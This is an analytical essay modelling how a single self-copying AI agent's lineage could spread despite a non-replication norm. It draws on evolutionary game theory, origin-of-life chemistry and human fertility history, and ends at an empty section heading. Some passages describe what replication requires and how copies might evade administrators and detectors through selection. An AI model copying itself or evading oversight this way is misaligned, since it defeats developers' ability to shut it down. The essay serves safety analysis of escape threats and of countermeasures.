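# Why a norm against self-copying fails once one replicator exists, and what could make it hold

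## The argument and the ideas it rests on

An AI agent is a program, built around a trained model, that carries out tasks over many steps with little human direction. It can run commands, send messages, write files and rent servers. It might also be able to set up a working copy of itself on another machine, and a developer who shut down the original would then still have to find the copy. An obvious safeguard is to train agents to refuse to copy themselves. When every agent in a population has this disposition, the population follows a non-replication norm. A non-replicator is any agent that does not copy itself, even if people copy it.

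Suppose a million agents are running and all follow the norm. Then one more agent appears, through a training error or because somebody built it on purpose, and it copies itself, as do its copies. This agent is a replicator, and it and all its descendants form a lineage. Suppose also that each replicator makes one working copy every five days on average, a copying rate (b) of 0.2 per day, and that replicators fail, are shut down or are deleted at a removal rate (m) of 0.1 per day. While the lineage is rare, it grows at r = b − m, here 0.1 per day. Its expected size after t days is e^(rt), which doubles about once a week and reaches a million after about 138 days, if machines do not run out first. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the worry that a lineage can grow this large while the agents that follow the norm add none to their own number.

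Set out as steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A replicator's copies inherit the tendency to copy, so they are replicators too.
2. An agent that refuses to copy itself leaves no descendants, so its refusal passes to nobody.
3. Once one replicator exists, replicators therefore multiply while non-replicators do not, and in time replicators make up most of the population.
4. The norm therefore protects the population only as long as no replicator ever appears. Prevention must never fail.

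Surprisingly, a norm against self-copying can fail even if 999,999 agents in a million keep it. Each agent's refusal governs only its own copying, and neither slows a replicator down nor removes any of its copies. If non-replicators do nothing except refuse, the lineage grows among a million of them just as it would among a thousand.

### What natural selection requires

The argument comes from the theory of natural selection. Biologists usually give three conditions for selection. Individuals must differ in some trait (variation), offspring must resemble their parents in that trait (heredity), and individuals with some versions of it must leave more offspring than others (unequal reproduction). When all three hold, the more prolific versions become more common with each generation. Software can meet these conditions as well as animals can, because they don't require genes, sex or a wish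 to reproduce.

A population in which no agent copies itself still has plenty of variation. Its agents may run on different models or under different instructions, and some may refuse more firmly than others. But it has no heredity and no unequal reproduction, because no agent has offspring. Agents can still disappear at different rates. If operators shut down the unreliable ones first, the survivors will be more reliable on average than the original million. However, this process only selects among existing agents, so it uses up variety and cannot build on its own results.

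A single replicator supplies both missing conditions at once. Its copy resembles it, which is heredity, and it has one descendant where every other agent has none, which is unequal reproduction. This is why the argument turns on one agent and not on some critical proportion of rule-breakers. (It also assumes that agents come only from other agents. In practice companies start new agents all the time, and a refusing agent that people choose to copy does have successors.)

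### A copy, a growing lineage, and selection within it

The numbered argument moves quickly from the existence of a replicator to its dominance, treating three events as one even though they need not follow from one another.

An agent can copy itself once without starting a lasting population. The copy may crash, its rented server may lapse when the money runs out, or an administrator may notice an unfamiliar process and kill it. A demonstration that an agent can copy itself once is therefore not evidence that its copies would survive and multiply.

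For the lineage to grow, replicators must make copies faster than they are lost. Equivalently, the reproduction number b/m, which is the average number of copies a replicator makes before it is lost, must be greater than 1. In the example above it is 2. If the removal rate rises from 0.1 to 0.3 per day and nothing else changes, the reproduction number falls to about 0.67. The lineage is then subcritical, meaning that it dwindles and dies out, even though every copy works and inherits the tendency to copy. So the third step of the argument does not follow from the first two without a further premise, that copying outpaces removal. Whether that premise is true depends on the replicator's environment. Even when it is true, a lineage of two or three members can die out by chance. Biologists call a lineage established once it has survived its first few generations and chance is no longer likely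 to end it.

Selection within a lineage also requires differences between copies that the copies pass on. A lineage of exact duplicates can fill every machine within reach without changing. But if one copy happens to run with slightly altered instructions, and these lead it to pick cheaper servers or to use process names that administrators overlook, its descendants will become a growing share of the lineage. Growth leaves more copies for anyone trying to stop the lineage to find, while selection means that a detection method that worked on the founder may fail on its descendants, because the copies it misses are the ones that go on copying.

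### Where the argument comes from

The argument is older than AI and was originally about birth control. In *The next million years*, Darwin (1952) forecast the human future over the time that an animal species typically lasts. The author was Charles Galton Darwin, a theoretical physicist and grandson of the naturalist. According to Time's *Million-Year Prophecy*, he used "social physics", in which individual people are as erratic as single molecules in a gas, but very large numbers of them over long periods should behave as predictably as gas pressure. He forecast that population would press against the food supply despite birth control, because he expected people who limited their families to be replaced by people who did not. Time likened this to Gresham's Law, the rule that bad money drives out good.

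Darwin's forecast also contained an early version of the claim that prevention must never fail. According to Time's summary, he thought a strong world government could limit population by drastic action, but no such government would last more than a few centuries. As soon as it weakened even slightly, some group would begin to outbreed the rest.

The following year he restated the case in reply to a critic, General Osborn, who had told the Planned Parenthood Federation that voluntary family planning would be enough to control population. In *Comments on General Osborn's Address*, Darwin (1953) assumed the best case for Osborn, a cheap contraceptive pill that anyone in the world could use. People who took it would tend to have smaller families than people who refused it, so there was "a strong premium in favour of refusal". He expected the pill's most conspicuous effect to be a great strengthening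 of any religious creed that forbade it, since the faithful would have the largest families and most children adopt their parents' creed. He considered the objection that children from small families get a better upbringing, but answered that the children of large families also survive in prosperous times, and that greater numbers are themselves an advantage in times of disorder.

Darwin paired this argument about creeds with one about a slower change in instincts. Natural selection had favoured sexual desire, which produced children, and parental feeling, which kept them alive. Contraception let people satisfy sexual desire without having children, so births came to depend on a direct wish for children, which varies greatly between people. Those with the strongest wish will presumably have the most children, so the wish should become more common. He called this a "thermodynamic" argument,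 meaning that it rested on general principle and not on immediate experience, and he expected the change to take thousands of years. He wrote that "my argument falls to the ground" if contraception turned out not to limit families, as seemed to be the case in America at the time.

The reply appeared in the *Eugenics Review*, and Darwin shared much of that journal's outlook; he discussed compulsory contraception for some groups as a likely development. The selection argument requires only that differences in family size pass from parents to children, genetically or otherwise, so it does not depend on those views.

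In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) argued that appeals to conscience select against the people who heed them. The essay, by the biologist Garrett Hardin, is best known for its picture of a pasture open to all, where each herdsman gains the full value of an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. Hardin credited Darwin with the argument about conscience. When people are asked to have fewer children, some will respond more than others, and those who respond least will supply more of the next generation. Hardin noted that the attitude need not be genetic, because upbringing can also pass it on. He then extended the argument from birth control to every case in which a society asks people to spare a shared resource for the common good.

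Both men were attacking voluntary restraint, but neither thought that every kind of restraint was hopeless. Hardin proposed coercion agreed to by the majority of those affected. Darwin was gloomier, but he observed that societies still need criminal law and police after thousands of years of moral teaching, and he conceded that taxes and family allowances can influence a country's population for a time. He wanted any proposal to produce a "stable equilibrium", a state that would last once people had reached it. Evolutionary theory now has an exact counterpart, the evolutionarily stable strategy, which no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone follows it.

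The AI case is in some ways starker than Darwin's. His pill users still had children, only fewer, so he predicted a gradual shift, whereas an agent that refuses to copy itself leaves no offspring. AI generations could also be much shorter. A hundred human generations take roughly three thousand years, but a lineage whose members copy themselves every ten days would pass through a hundred in under three years.

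The human case may be a poor guide in another respect. *A Depressing World* (1952), the Spectator's review of Darwin's book, found one of its assumptions unclear, namely that mankind must count as a wild animal and not a domestic one. The distinction matters for AI because it affects which traits spread. A trait spreads among wild animals if it helps them reproduce, but breeders decide which domestic animals reproduce, so a trait such as docility can spread because breeders like it. AI agents that exist in large numbers today mostly do so because companies and their customers chose to run them, which makes them more like domestic animals than wild ones. A replicator would be an exception because it would reproduce on its own account.

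### What a copy of an AI agent consists of

A working copy of an agent needs three things: the model's weights, the software that runs them, and a machine to run on.

The weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model responds to any input. They are stored in files that anyone with access can copy exactly. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. The running software includes the program that loads the weights and performs the calculations, and the layer that turns a model into an agent: its standing instructions, the tools it can call, its stored notes, and the passwords or keys that let it into other systems. The machine needs enough fast memory to hold the weights, which for a large model usually means several specialised processors. It also needs electricity and a network connection, and someone has to pay for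 all of this. Weights that sit on a disk and are never run are not a replicator, because they will never make another copy.

Many agents have no access to their own weights and instead call a model hosted by a company. Such an agent can still install its instructions and tools on a second computer and have the new installation call the same model. This creates a second working agent, but the company can stop both by closing an account. An agent that runs on weights it can read, such as those of a model published for download, can make copies that do not share this dependence. This difference directly affects the removal rate. Not every agent that starts another agent is a replicator. Agents routinely launch helpers for part of a task, and a helper that stops when the task is done and starts no copies of its own does not begin a lineage.

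Whether a copy inherits the tendency to copy itself depends on where that tendency is stored. If training put it into the weights, every complete copy has it. If it came from an instruction, such as a user's order to spread to other machines, a copy has it only when the instruction is copied along with the weights. If it arose during one long conversation, a copy that starts with an empty memory may lack it. The weights and the instructions roughly correspond to Darwin's two routes, instinct and creed. Because a duplicated file is identical to the original, heredity can be far more exact than in humans, and variation may be scarcer. Variation can still arise through edited instructions, accumulated notes, further training, or compression of the weights to fit a smaller machine.

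The argument does not settle whether refusal can spread when people decide which agents to copy, or how likely a lone replicator is to get past its first few copies. It also does not address what non-replicators might do besides refuse. If they can deny replicators machines and money, or find and delete copies faster than new ones appear, a single failure of prevention need not be decisive. The question is then how reliably they must do so, and for how long.

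## Why refusing to copy is not an evolutionarily stable strategy

In *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), the biologist John Maynard Smith and the population geneticist George Price asked why animals of the same species often settle fights by display and seldom by serious injury. They treated each way of fighting as an inherited strategy and measured its payoff in offspring. To answer the question, they introduced the concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS).

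Write E(A, B) for the payoff to an individual that plays strategy A among others that play B. A strategy S is an ESS if, for every alternative T, one of these two conditions holds:

- against S, S earns more than T does: E(S, S) > E(T, S)
- against S the two earn the same, but against T, S earns more: E(S, S) = E(T, S), while E(S, T) > E(T, T)

The first condition applies when almost everybody plays S. A newcomer that plays T meets almost only S-players, and if it does worse than they do, it leaves fewer offspring and T disappears. The second condition covers ties. If T does exactly as well as S while it is rare, it can become more common by luck. T-players then begin to meet one another, and S is stable only if S-players do better against T-players than T-players do against each other.

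For AI agents, the payoff can be the number of agents that one agent accounts for a day later: itself, if it is still running, plus any working copies it has made. Suppose non-replicators disappear at a daily rate d and replicators at the removal rate m. The two rates may differ because copying can be risky. An agent that rents servers and moves large files gives administrators more to notice. When nearly every agent refuses to copy itself, the expected payoffs are:

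- E(refuse, refuse) = 1 − d
- E(copy, refuse) = 1 − m + b

Refusal meets the first condition only if 1 − d is greater than 1 − m + b, which rearranges to b < m − d. Here m − d is the extra daily risk of removal that comes with copying, so refusal fails whenever the copying rate exceeds that extra risk. If b is 0.2 and both removal rates are 0.1, a non-replicator leaves an average of 0.9 agents the next day and a replicator leaves 1.1. Refusal would be stable only if replicators disappeared at a rate above 0.3 per day, three times the rate for non-replicators.

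If b equals m − d exactly, the payoffs tie and the second condition applies. Refusal fails that condition too, because a replicator's expected payoff is 1 − m + b and a non-replicator's is 1 − d whether their neighbours copy or refuse, so the payoffs stay equal.

Many strategies that resist invasion are stable because an invader's success depends on how the existing players respond to it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, the strategy "tit for tat" cooperates at first and then does whatever the other player did last. A population of such players can hold off a few constant defectors, because a defector gains once from each partner and then gets no further cooperation. Non-replicators impose no such penalty on a replicator for copying itself.

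The ESS test also slightly overstates the stability of refusal. Maynard Smith and Price assumed that offspring inherit their parents' strategy, but a non-replicator has no offspring, so its payoff of 1 − d comes entirely from its own survival. Even if copying were so dangerous that refusal passed the test, a population of non-replicators would shrink every day unless somebody kept starting new ones. A realistic analysis has to include the supply of new non-replicators.

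### How a rare replicator grows

Biologists use invasion analysis to test whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable. They let the resident population settle to a steady size, add a few individuals of a new type, and calculate that type's growth rate while it is still rare. If the rate is positive, the newcomers can invade, and if it is negative, they die out.

Let N be the number of non-replicators and R the number of replicators. Operators start s new non-replicators each day, and each one disappears at the daily rate d. Two equations then describe the population:

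- change in N per day = s − d × N
- change in R per day = (b − m) × R

The first equation has a steady state at N = s/d, where operators start as many agents as disappear. Below that level starts exceed losses and N rises, and above it N falls. If operators start 100,000 agents a day and d is 0.1, so that an agent runs for ten days on average, the population settles at a million.

The second equation has no such resting point. If b is greater than m, R grows exponentially at the rate r = b − m. If a single replicator's lineage doubles every five days, r is about 0.14 per day. After 100 days, the lineage has doubled twenty times and, chance aside, has 1,048,576 members.

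| Day | Replicators | Non-replicators | Replicators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 | 1,000,000 | 0.003% |
| 50 | 1,024 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 75 | 32,768 | 1,000,000 | 3% |
| 100 | 1,048,576 | 1,000,000 | 51% |
| 115 | 8,388,608 | 1,000,000 | 89% |

Replicators multiply at the same rate throughout, but for the first fifty days they make up at most about one in a thousand agents, so a random sample of a few hundred agents would probably contain none.

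The second equation does not contain N, so a larger majority of refusing agents does not slow the lineage. With ten million non-replicators instead of one million, the lineage would still reach a million on day 100. It would need another 3.3 doublings, or about 17 days, to outnumber the non-replicators, but only because there are more of them.

In most biological invasions, the residents affect the newcomer's growth rate because they eat the same food or fight for the same territory. Non-replicators could have a similar effect if they lowered b or raised m. For example, if each of them reported the copies it came across, m would rise with N, and the size of the majority would matter. But reporting copies is separate from refusing to make them, and an agent can do either without the other.

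### Copiers that beat refusal and still die out

The two tests can give different results, because refusal fails the ESS test when b exceeds m − d, while a replicator's lineage grows only when b exceeds m. Suppose b is 0.2, d is 0.1, and administrators are fairly good at finding replicators, so m is 0.25. A replicator's daily payoff is then 0.95 and a non-replicator's is 0.9, so refusal is not an ESS. But the lineage's growth rate is −0.05 per day, so it shrinks.

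In an extreme case, operators stop launching new agents when there are a million non-replicators and a thousand replicators. Both groups then decline, the non-replicators at 10 percent a day and the replicators at 5 percent. The replicators' share rises steadily and reaches one half after about 138 days, when on average one agent of each type is left. If operators instead keep launching new agents at the same rate, the non-replicators stay at a million and the replicators die out without ever becoming common.

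The ESS test compares the relative success of different types. Relative success determines the outcome when the total population is held steady, because one type can then gain only what another loses. Animal populations often come close to this because food or territory limits their numbers. The test is a poor guide when population size depends mainly on how many agents operators start. In the example, at any removal rate between 0.2 and 0.3 per day, refusal is not an ESS, but the lineage still dies out. Replicators therefore won't necessarily take over just because refusal is not an ESS. People who want to stop a lineage need only push m above b, which is easier than making refusal an ESS.

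This conclusion assumes that b and m stay the same as the lineage grows, which may not be true. *The Prebiotic Emergence Of Biological Evolution* (2024), a theoretical study of the origin of life, applied invasion analysis to molecules that speed up their own production. Some of these molecules are cooperative, meaning that each one reproduces faster as their number rises. A cooperative population can start in a state where breakdown outpaces growth and still cross into one where growth outpaces breakdown, and this is likely for some model parameters. A replicator lineage might behave the same way if its members pooled money for servers or restarted one another after failures. One such agent would die out but a hundred released together might not, so a calculation that starts with a single replicator would not reveal the danger.

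### Invasion without replacement

R does not appear in the first equation, and N does not appear in the second. On day 115 of the example, there are more than eight million replicators and still one million non-replicators, the same number as on day 0. The non-replicators' share has fallen from nearly 100 percent to 11 percent, although they have lost no agents beyond the usual turnover.

Replicators can come to make up most of the population without displacing any of the agents that refuse to copy themselves. If eight million uncontrolled agents are dangerous in themselves, it hardly helps that a million well-behaved ones are still running. But those million matter a great deal if people are counting on them to do useful work or to help find the uncontrolled ones.

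Textbooks often go straight from invasion to replacement, reasonably, because they usually consider a mutant that differs only slightly from the resident and lives on the same resources, so each gain for the mutant leaves less for the resident. A replicator differs greatly from a non-replicator and may run on machines that no operator was going to use, so replacement requires the extra assumption that the two types compete for something both need, such as machines.

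### Copying molecules and the chemistry they came from

A mathematical model of the origin of life combines a population that does not copy itself but has a steady supply from outside, a type that does copy itself, and competition between them. *Prevolutionary dynamics and the origin of evolution* (Nowak and Ohtsuki, 2008) describes a chemistry called "prelife", in which small building blocks join at random into chains, as the units of RNA do, but no chain can serve as a pattern for another. Even without copying, chains can differ and some can be more common than others.

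In the simplest version there are two kinds of building block, 0 and 1, and chains grow at one end only. The chain 010 can therefore form only from 01, and it can turn into either 0100 or 0101. Let x_i be the abundance of chain i, x_p the abundance of its precursor (the chain one block shorter), a_i the rate at which the precursor turns into i, and d the rate at which chains of any kind break down or wash away. Then:

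change in x_i = a_i × x_p − (d + a_i0 + a_i1) × x_i

The first term is the supply from the precursor. The bracket contains the losses from breakdown and from growth into the two longer chains i0 and i1. When one chain grows into another, the first loses what the second gains, so growth cancels out in the total. The total changes only through breakdown and the formation of new chains of length one, at the rate a_0 + a_1. It settles at (a_0 + a_1)/d, which corresponds to s/d for the non-replicators, except that chemistry provides the supply instead of the operators.

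Now suppose that some chains can copy themselves. The equation gains one more term:

change in x_i = a_i × x_p − (d + a_i0 + a_i1) × x_i + ρ × x_i × (f_i − φ)

Here f_i is the relative copying rate of chain i, which is zero for a chain that cannot copy, and ρ is the overall strength of copying, which may depend on temperature or the supply of building blocks. The term φ is a deduction that applies equally to every chain and keeps the total population constant. It represents competition, since when some chains multiply, the rest must shrink in number.

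Nowak and Ohtsuki found a sharp transition. Below a critical copying rate the mixture looks much as it did before copying was possible, and above it the copying chains take over. *Originator dynamics*, by Manapat, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), shows where a lower limit on that rate comes from, in a simplified version with one kind of building block and a single growth rate a for all chains. At equilibrium, the abundance of a chain with copying rate f, divided by that of its precursor, is:

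a / (a + d − ρ × (f − φ))

Without copying, this ratio is a/(a + d), which is less than one, so every chain is rarer than the one it grew from. If a equals d, each additional block halves the abundance. A chain becomes more common than its precursor only when ρ × (f − φ) is greater than d. Since φ cannot be negative in this version, ρ × f must exceed d, so a chain has to copy itself faster than it breaks down. This is the same requirement as b > m. Manapat, Chen and Nowak (2010), in *The basic reproductive ratio of life*, use a term from epidemiology to state their condition, which is that copying changes the mixture when the copying chains' basic reproductive ratio, the counterpart of b/m, is greater than one.

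Copying faster than breakdown is necessary in this chemistry but may not be enough. In one example that Manapat and colleagues computed, a and d are both 1, and all chains between 3 and 15 blocks long copy themselves at a relative rate of 1. The lower limit on ρ is then 1, but the copying chains do not overtake their precursors until ρ reaches about 3.3. The gap arises because the copying chains compete with one another for room. By that point they already make up about 70 percent of the population, which has raised φ to about 0.7.

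*From Prelife to Life* (Chen and Nowak, 2012) models competition between two families of chains, a case closer to the contest between replicators and longer-lived agents that refuse to copy. Chains in family A broke down at a rate of 1, and those between 6 and 10 blocks long could copy themselves. Chains in family B broke down at half that rate but could not copy. When copying was weak, B was more common because its chains lasted longer. Past a critical copying rate, A took over almost the whole mixture, even though all its chains were less durable. Copying above this threshold outweighs durability because its effect compounds, while greater durability increases the numbers of a non-copying type only in proportion.

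The same difference affects selection within each population. Chen and Nowak describe selection without copying as blunt and selection with copying as sharp. If operators start 10 percent more agents of one non-copying model than of another, and the agents of both last equally long, the first will stay 10 percent more common. If one replicator lineage grows at 0.11 per day and another at 0.10, the faster one will be ten times as large after about 230 days, and the gap will keep widening.

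The paper concludes that life eventually destroys prelife, which appears to contradict the two-equation model, where non-replicators stay at s/d. The difference comes from φ. Suppose that crowding adds an equal loss c to both types of agent, so that non-replicators disappear at a rate of d + c and replicators grow at a rate of b − m − c. Replicators stop growing when c reaches b − m, and non-replicators then settle at s/(d + b − m). With the earlier figures, they fall from a million to about 420,000. Faster copying would reduce them further, but never to zero while operators kept starting 100,000 a day.

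Crowding does not affect whether the lineage can invade. If the population was in balance before the replicator appeared, c starts at zero, and invasion still depends on whether b exceeds m. The chemical model therefore supports the threshold found for AI agents, but it is theoretical and does not show how large b or m would be for software.

### Restraint among animals that do reproduce

Some biologists once thought that natural selection could favour holding back from reproduction, and the debate over this idea is the closest precedent for a norm against copying. In *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962), the zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals limit their own numbers before they run out of food. He thought that territories and social rank kept some adults from breeding, and that mass gatherings, such as the evening flights of starlings, let animals sense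 how crowded they were. He explained this restraint by selection between groups, in which groups that bred without limit would strip their food supply and die out, and restrained groups would survive and occupy the empty ground.

The reply was that unrestrained breeders spread inside a restrained group. Suppose that restrained parents leave two surviving offspring each and that one parent in a thousand leaves three. If offspring take after their parents, the ratio of unrestrained to restrained parents grows by half each generation, and the unrestrained type makes up half the group after about 17 generations. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), the biologist George Williams argued that this process will nearly always outpace selection between groups, because individuals are replaced far more often than groups. He also thought that most of the evidence for restraint had a simpler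 explanation. For example, a bird that lays few eggs in a poor year may be raising as many young as it can feed.

Maynard Smith examined the same question in *Group Selection and Kin Selection* (1964), using an imaginary population of mice that live in haystacks. A single fertilised female founds the colony in each haystack. Aggressive mice replace timid ones wherever the two live together, but an all-timid colony sends out more emigrants at the end of the season. Timidity can survive in this model only if colonies stay almost completely isolated while they grow, because a few aggressive immigrants in each haystack are enough to prevent this.

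Most biologists accepted these criticisms of Wynne-Edwards's general theory, but later work found conditions in which restraint persists, most of which depend on who lives next to whom. In *The evolution of reproductive restraint through social communication* (2004), Justin Werfel and Yaneer Bar-Yam simulated consumers that live on a grid, eat a resource that regrows locally, and place their offspring close by. An unrestrained consumer does well at first, but its descendants fill the surrounding area, exhaust the resource there and die out together, because their neighbours are mostly one another. Restrained consumers nearby still have food, and their offspring move into the empty area once the resource has recovered. Restraint could persist even when it relied on signals between neighbours about crowding, the part of Wynne-Edwards's proposal that his critics had found least plausible.

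*A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) reached a compatible result mathematically. It found that natural selection favours defectors in a population without structure, where anyone is equally likely to meet anyone else. On a network, where individuals deal only with their neighbours, cooperators can prevail if the benefit they give, divided by what they lose by giving it, is greater than the average number of neighbours. When an individual dies in the model, its neighbours compete to fill the gap with offspring. Cooperators tend to have other cooperators beside them, so they are in better condition to win that competition.

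In both models, restraint spreads only if restrained individuals have offspring. In the grid model, an overexploited area empties whether or not anyone nearby is restrained, and restraint spreads when the young of restrained parents move in. If a lineage of replicators used up the stolen accounts it ran on and collapsed, the non-replicators on neighbouring machines could not fill the space, because they don't copy themselves. It would stay empty until an operator started new agents there or another replicator arrived. Non-replicators could not spread in the network model either, because they never compete for vacant places.

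*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) defines cooperation as replicators giving up "some of their reproductive potential" to help one another, and observes that selection opposes it unless a specific mechanism supports it. Wynne-Edwards's grouse and Darwin's pill users still had some young, so a mechanism that improved the prospects of those few could in principle make up for the smaller number. It could not make up for having no offspring, because there would be none whose prospects it could improve. If AI replicators spread across machines that they could exhaust, the grid model suggests that selection might favour lineages that copied themselves slowly over faster ones, but it gives no reason to expect lineages that had stopped copying altogether.

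Worker ants are extremely common even though most never breed, and ant colonies have produced such workers for tens of millions of years. Their sterility persists because the queen carries the same genes and passes them on to the next generation of workers. A trait that prevents some individuals from reproducing can therefore persist, provided that other individuals that carry it reproduce and pass it on.

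## How refusal can be passed on when someone else does the copying

The second step of the argument, that an agent that refuses to copy itself passes its refusal to nobody, is true if agents do all the copying. But a company usually trains a model once, stores the weights, and starts as many copies as its customers will pay for. If training put the refusal into the weights, every copy refuses too, so a developer can start a million refusing agents without any agent copying itself.

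Heredity only requires offspring to resemble their parents, no matter who does the copying. Cultivated bananas have no working seeds, yet they grow across the tropics because farmers replant their shoots. A model that refuses to copy itself can spread in the same way when people copy it, and its copies are more exact.

Exact inheritance also passes on flaws. Suppose a model refuses to copy itself in every situation its developer tested, but does so when it encounters one rare error message. Every copy has this gap. If a single agent would encounter the message once in a million days, a million copies running together will encounter it about once a day.

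Refusal passes less reliably from one model to the next. A successor trained from scratch doesn't start from the old weights, so the developer has to train the refusal in again and check that it worked.

### Adding developer copying to the model

Let a be the developer copying rate, the average number of new copies that developers start each day for every non-replicator already running. As before, d is the daily rate at which non-replicators disappear. The two equations become:

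- change in N per day = (a − d) × N
- change in R per day = (b − m) × R

The earlier model, in which operators started s agents a day, is the case where a = s/N. With 100,000 starts a day and a million agents, a is 0.1, which equals d, so the population stays level.

The ratio of replicators to non-replicators now grows at (b − m) − (a − d), so replicators' share of the population shrinks if a − d is larger than b − m. Refusal then also passes the ESS test, since a non-replicator's expected payoff rises from 1 − d to 1 − d + a. Refusal can therefore be evolutionarily stable if developers copy refusing agents fast enough.

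Suppose b is 0.2 and m is 0.1, so the lineage grows at 0.1 per day, while a is 0.25 and d is 0.1, so non-replicators grow at 0.15. Start with a thousand replicators among a million non-replicators:

| Day | Replicators | Non-replicators | Replicators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 million | 0.10% |
| 15 | 4,482 | 9.5 million | 0.05% |
| 30 | 20,086 | 90 million | 0.02% |

The replicators' share falls by more than three quarters in a month, but their number rises twentyfold, and the number matters more than the share if each replicator can do damage. Refusal passes the ESS test here even though the lineage grows. In an earlier example the reverse happened, and the lineage died out although refusal failed the test.

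Developers could not keep up this pace, because they would be running eight billion agents by day 60. They start agents to meet demand, so a falls towards d once demand is met. If demand levels off at 100 million agents, the non-replicators reach that number on day 31. The replicators, still growing at 0.1 per day, reach it on day 115.

Developers must also be able to tell replicators from non-replicators. If they cannot, and copy both at the rate a, replicators grow at a + b − m and non-replicators at a − d. The a cancels, so refusal is again stable only if b is less than m − d.

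*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment with 60 small wells of bacteria, each started with equal numbers of red and green cells that differed only in their fluorescent marker. Every 48 hours the experimenters chose 30 wells, moved two samples of about a hundred cells from each into fresh wells, and discarded the rest. When they chose at random, the green cells, which grew slightly faster, had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the wells closest to an even mix, both colours survived. The slower red cells lasted because the experimenters decided which communities to copy, and cells had no other way to reach fresh food. If green cells had been able to reach new wells by themselves, choosing mixed communities would not have stopped them from spreading.

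### Sterile workers and celibate believers

In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin treated sterile worker insects as a serious difficulty for natural selection, because a worker cannot pass on the traits that make it a good worker. He answered that selection can act on the family as well as the individual, and compared workers to oxen. Oxen are castrated, but a farmer who wants long-horned oxen can keep breeding the bulls and cows that produce them.

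Genetics has since filled in the mechanism. In honeybees, the same genes can build a queen or a worker, depending mainly on what the larva eats. A gene that stops workers from laying eggs can sit in the queen without affecting her. If colonies with such workers raise more young queens, those queens carry the gene into new colonies and it spreads. A gene that sterilised queens as well would vanish within a generation. (Workers in some species also destroy one another's eggs, but that is enforcement and not inheritance.)

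A model that refuses to copy itself can still be copied from its stored weights file, roughly as the traits of sterile workers are passed on through the queen. Sterile workers raise the queen's young, so their sterility helps to pass itself on. Refusal to self-copy doesn't have to help in this way, because customers may buy the model for its coding and get the refusal with it. Refusal is therefore secure as long as it costs developers little. If customers came to prefer agents that could set themselves up on new servers without asking, developers would have a reason to remove it.

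The Shakers, a Christian sect, show how a group that does not reproduce can last by recruiting. Ann Lee brought a handful of followers from England to New York in 1774. Members were celibate, so the communities grew by winning converts and taking in children, many of whom left as adults. The sociologist William Bainbridge, working from census records, found roughly 3,500 to 4,000 Shakers between 1840 and 1860 but about 850 in 1900. Two remained after a death in January 2017.

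The equation for non-replicators with a fixed supply, s − d × N, describes the Shakers well. If a member stayed for 20 years on average, a society of 4,000 needed 200 recruits a year to hold its size. The rule of celibacy was the same in 1900 as in 1840, but recruitment had fallen. A developer can keep up the numbers more easily, since a new copy refuses to copy itself from the moment it starts and nobody has to persuade it.

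Over much of the same period, another American religious group, the Amish, grew by having children. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College estimates that there were about 5,000 Amish around 1900 and about 400,000 in 2024, which means the population doubled about every 20 years. The Amish make few converts and don't need them to grow, because couples have about six children on average and about 85 percent of those children join the church.

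### Family size and Hardin's prediction

The Amish are the kind of group that Darwin's grandson had in mind when he predicted that creeds opposed to contraception would spread. Hardin's version, that appeals for restraint select against the people who heed them, requires family size to pass from parents to children, which it does weakly. In rich countries, the correlation between the number of children people have and the number their parents had is usually between 0.1 and 0.2. Part of this correlation is genetic. Felix Tropf and colleagues (2015), who compared the DNA of British and Dutch women, estimated that common genetic differences account for about 10 percent of the variation in how many children women have.

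Even a weak correlation can matter, because large families supply more than their share of the next generation. Suppose women have two children on average, with a variance of two. The average child then comes from a family of three, because a mother of four contributes four children and a childless woman contributes none. If daughters inherit a fifth of their mothers' difference from the average, they will have an average of 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.2 children each, a rise of a tenth in one generation with no other change.

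In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (2019), Jason Collins and Lionel Page applied this reasoning to the United Nations population forecasts. The UN assumed that once a country had completed its shift to small families, its birth rate would settle around a long-term level. Collins and Page instead modelled fertility as partly heritable. In their model, birth rates rose over the century rather than levelling off, and the world's population in 2100 exceeded the UN's forecast of 11.2 billion.

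In *Correlations in fertility across generations* (2014), Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist modelled people who adopt lifestyles associated with different family sizes, partly from their parents and partly from others. If the set of lifestyles is fixed, those that favour large families become more common and fertility rises. If new lifestyles keep appearing and spreading quickly, fertility can stay low indefinitely, because selection never has time to take full effect on any one of them.

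Samuel Arenberg and colleagues (2022) raised a further objection in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*. A high-fertility group grows only if enough of its children stay and have large families themselves. If women in a group have four children each but only 45 percent of the children stay, each woman leaves 1.8 successors, fewer than the two needed to replace a couple. Amish women have about five children who stay, well above that threshold. Arenberg and colleagues also note that high-fertility groups may not keep their high fertility.

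The same arithmetic applies to replicators. If a replicator makes two copies before it is lost but only 40 percent of copies inherit the tendency to copy, it leaves 0.8 replicators on average, so the lineage is subcritical. Inheritance could be this low if the tendency came from one long conversation that most copies don't receive.

So far, birth rates have moved against Hardin's prediction. South Korea's fell to 0.72 children per woman in 2023, and in 2024 the UN lowered its forecast of world population in 2100 to about 10.2 billion, after a peak in the 2080s. These declines show that restraint can spread much faster than selection removes it. Selection may still be slowly raising birth rates while other influences lower them faster, and two or three generations are a short test. In each generation, many people who grew up in large families take their ideas about family size from schools,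 employers, friends and television, and have small families themselves. Developer copying similarly brings refusal to AI agents from outside their population, so its spread does not depend on refusers having offspring.

The parallel is limited. Schools and television influence the children of large families directly, but a developer who trains refusal into new agents has no direct influence over the descendants of a replicator that has left the developer's machines.

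### Breeders, ecosystems and the dispute over domestication

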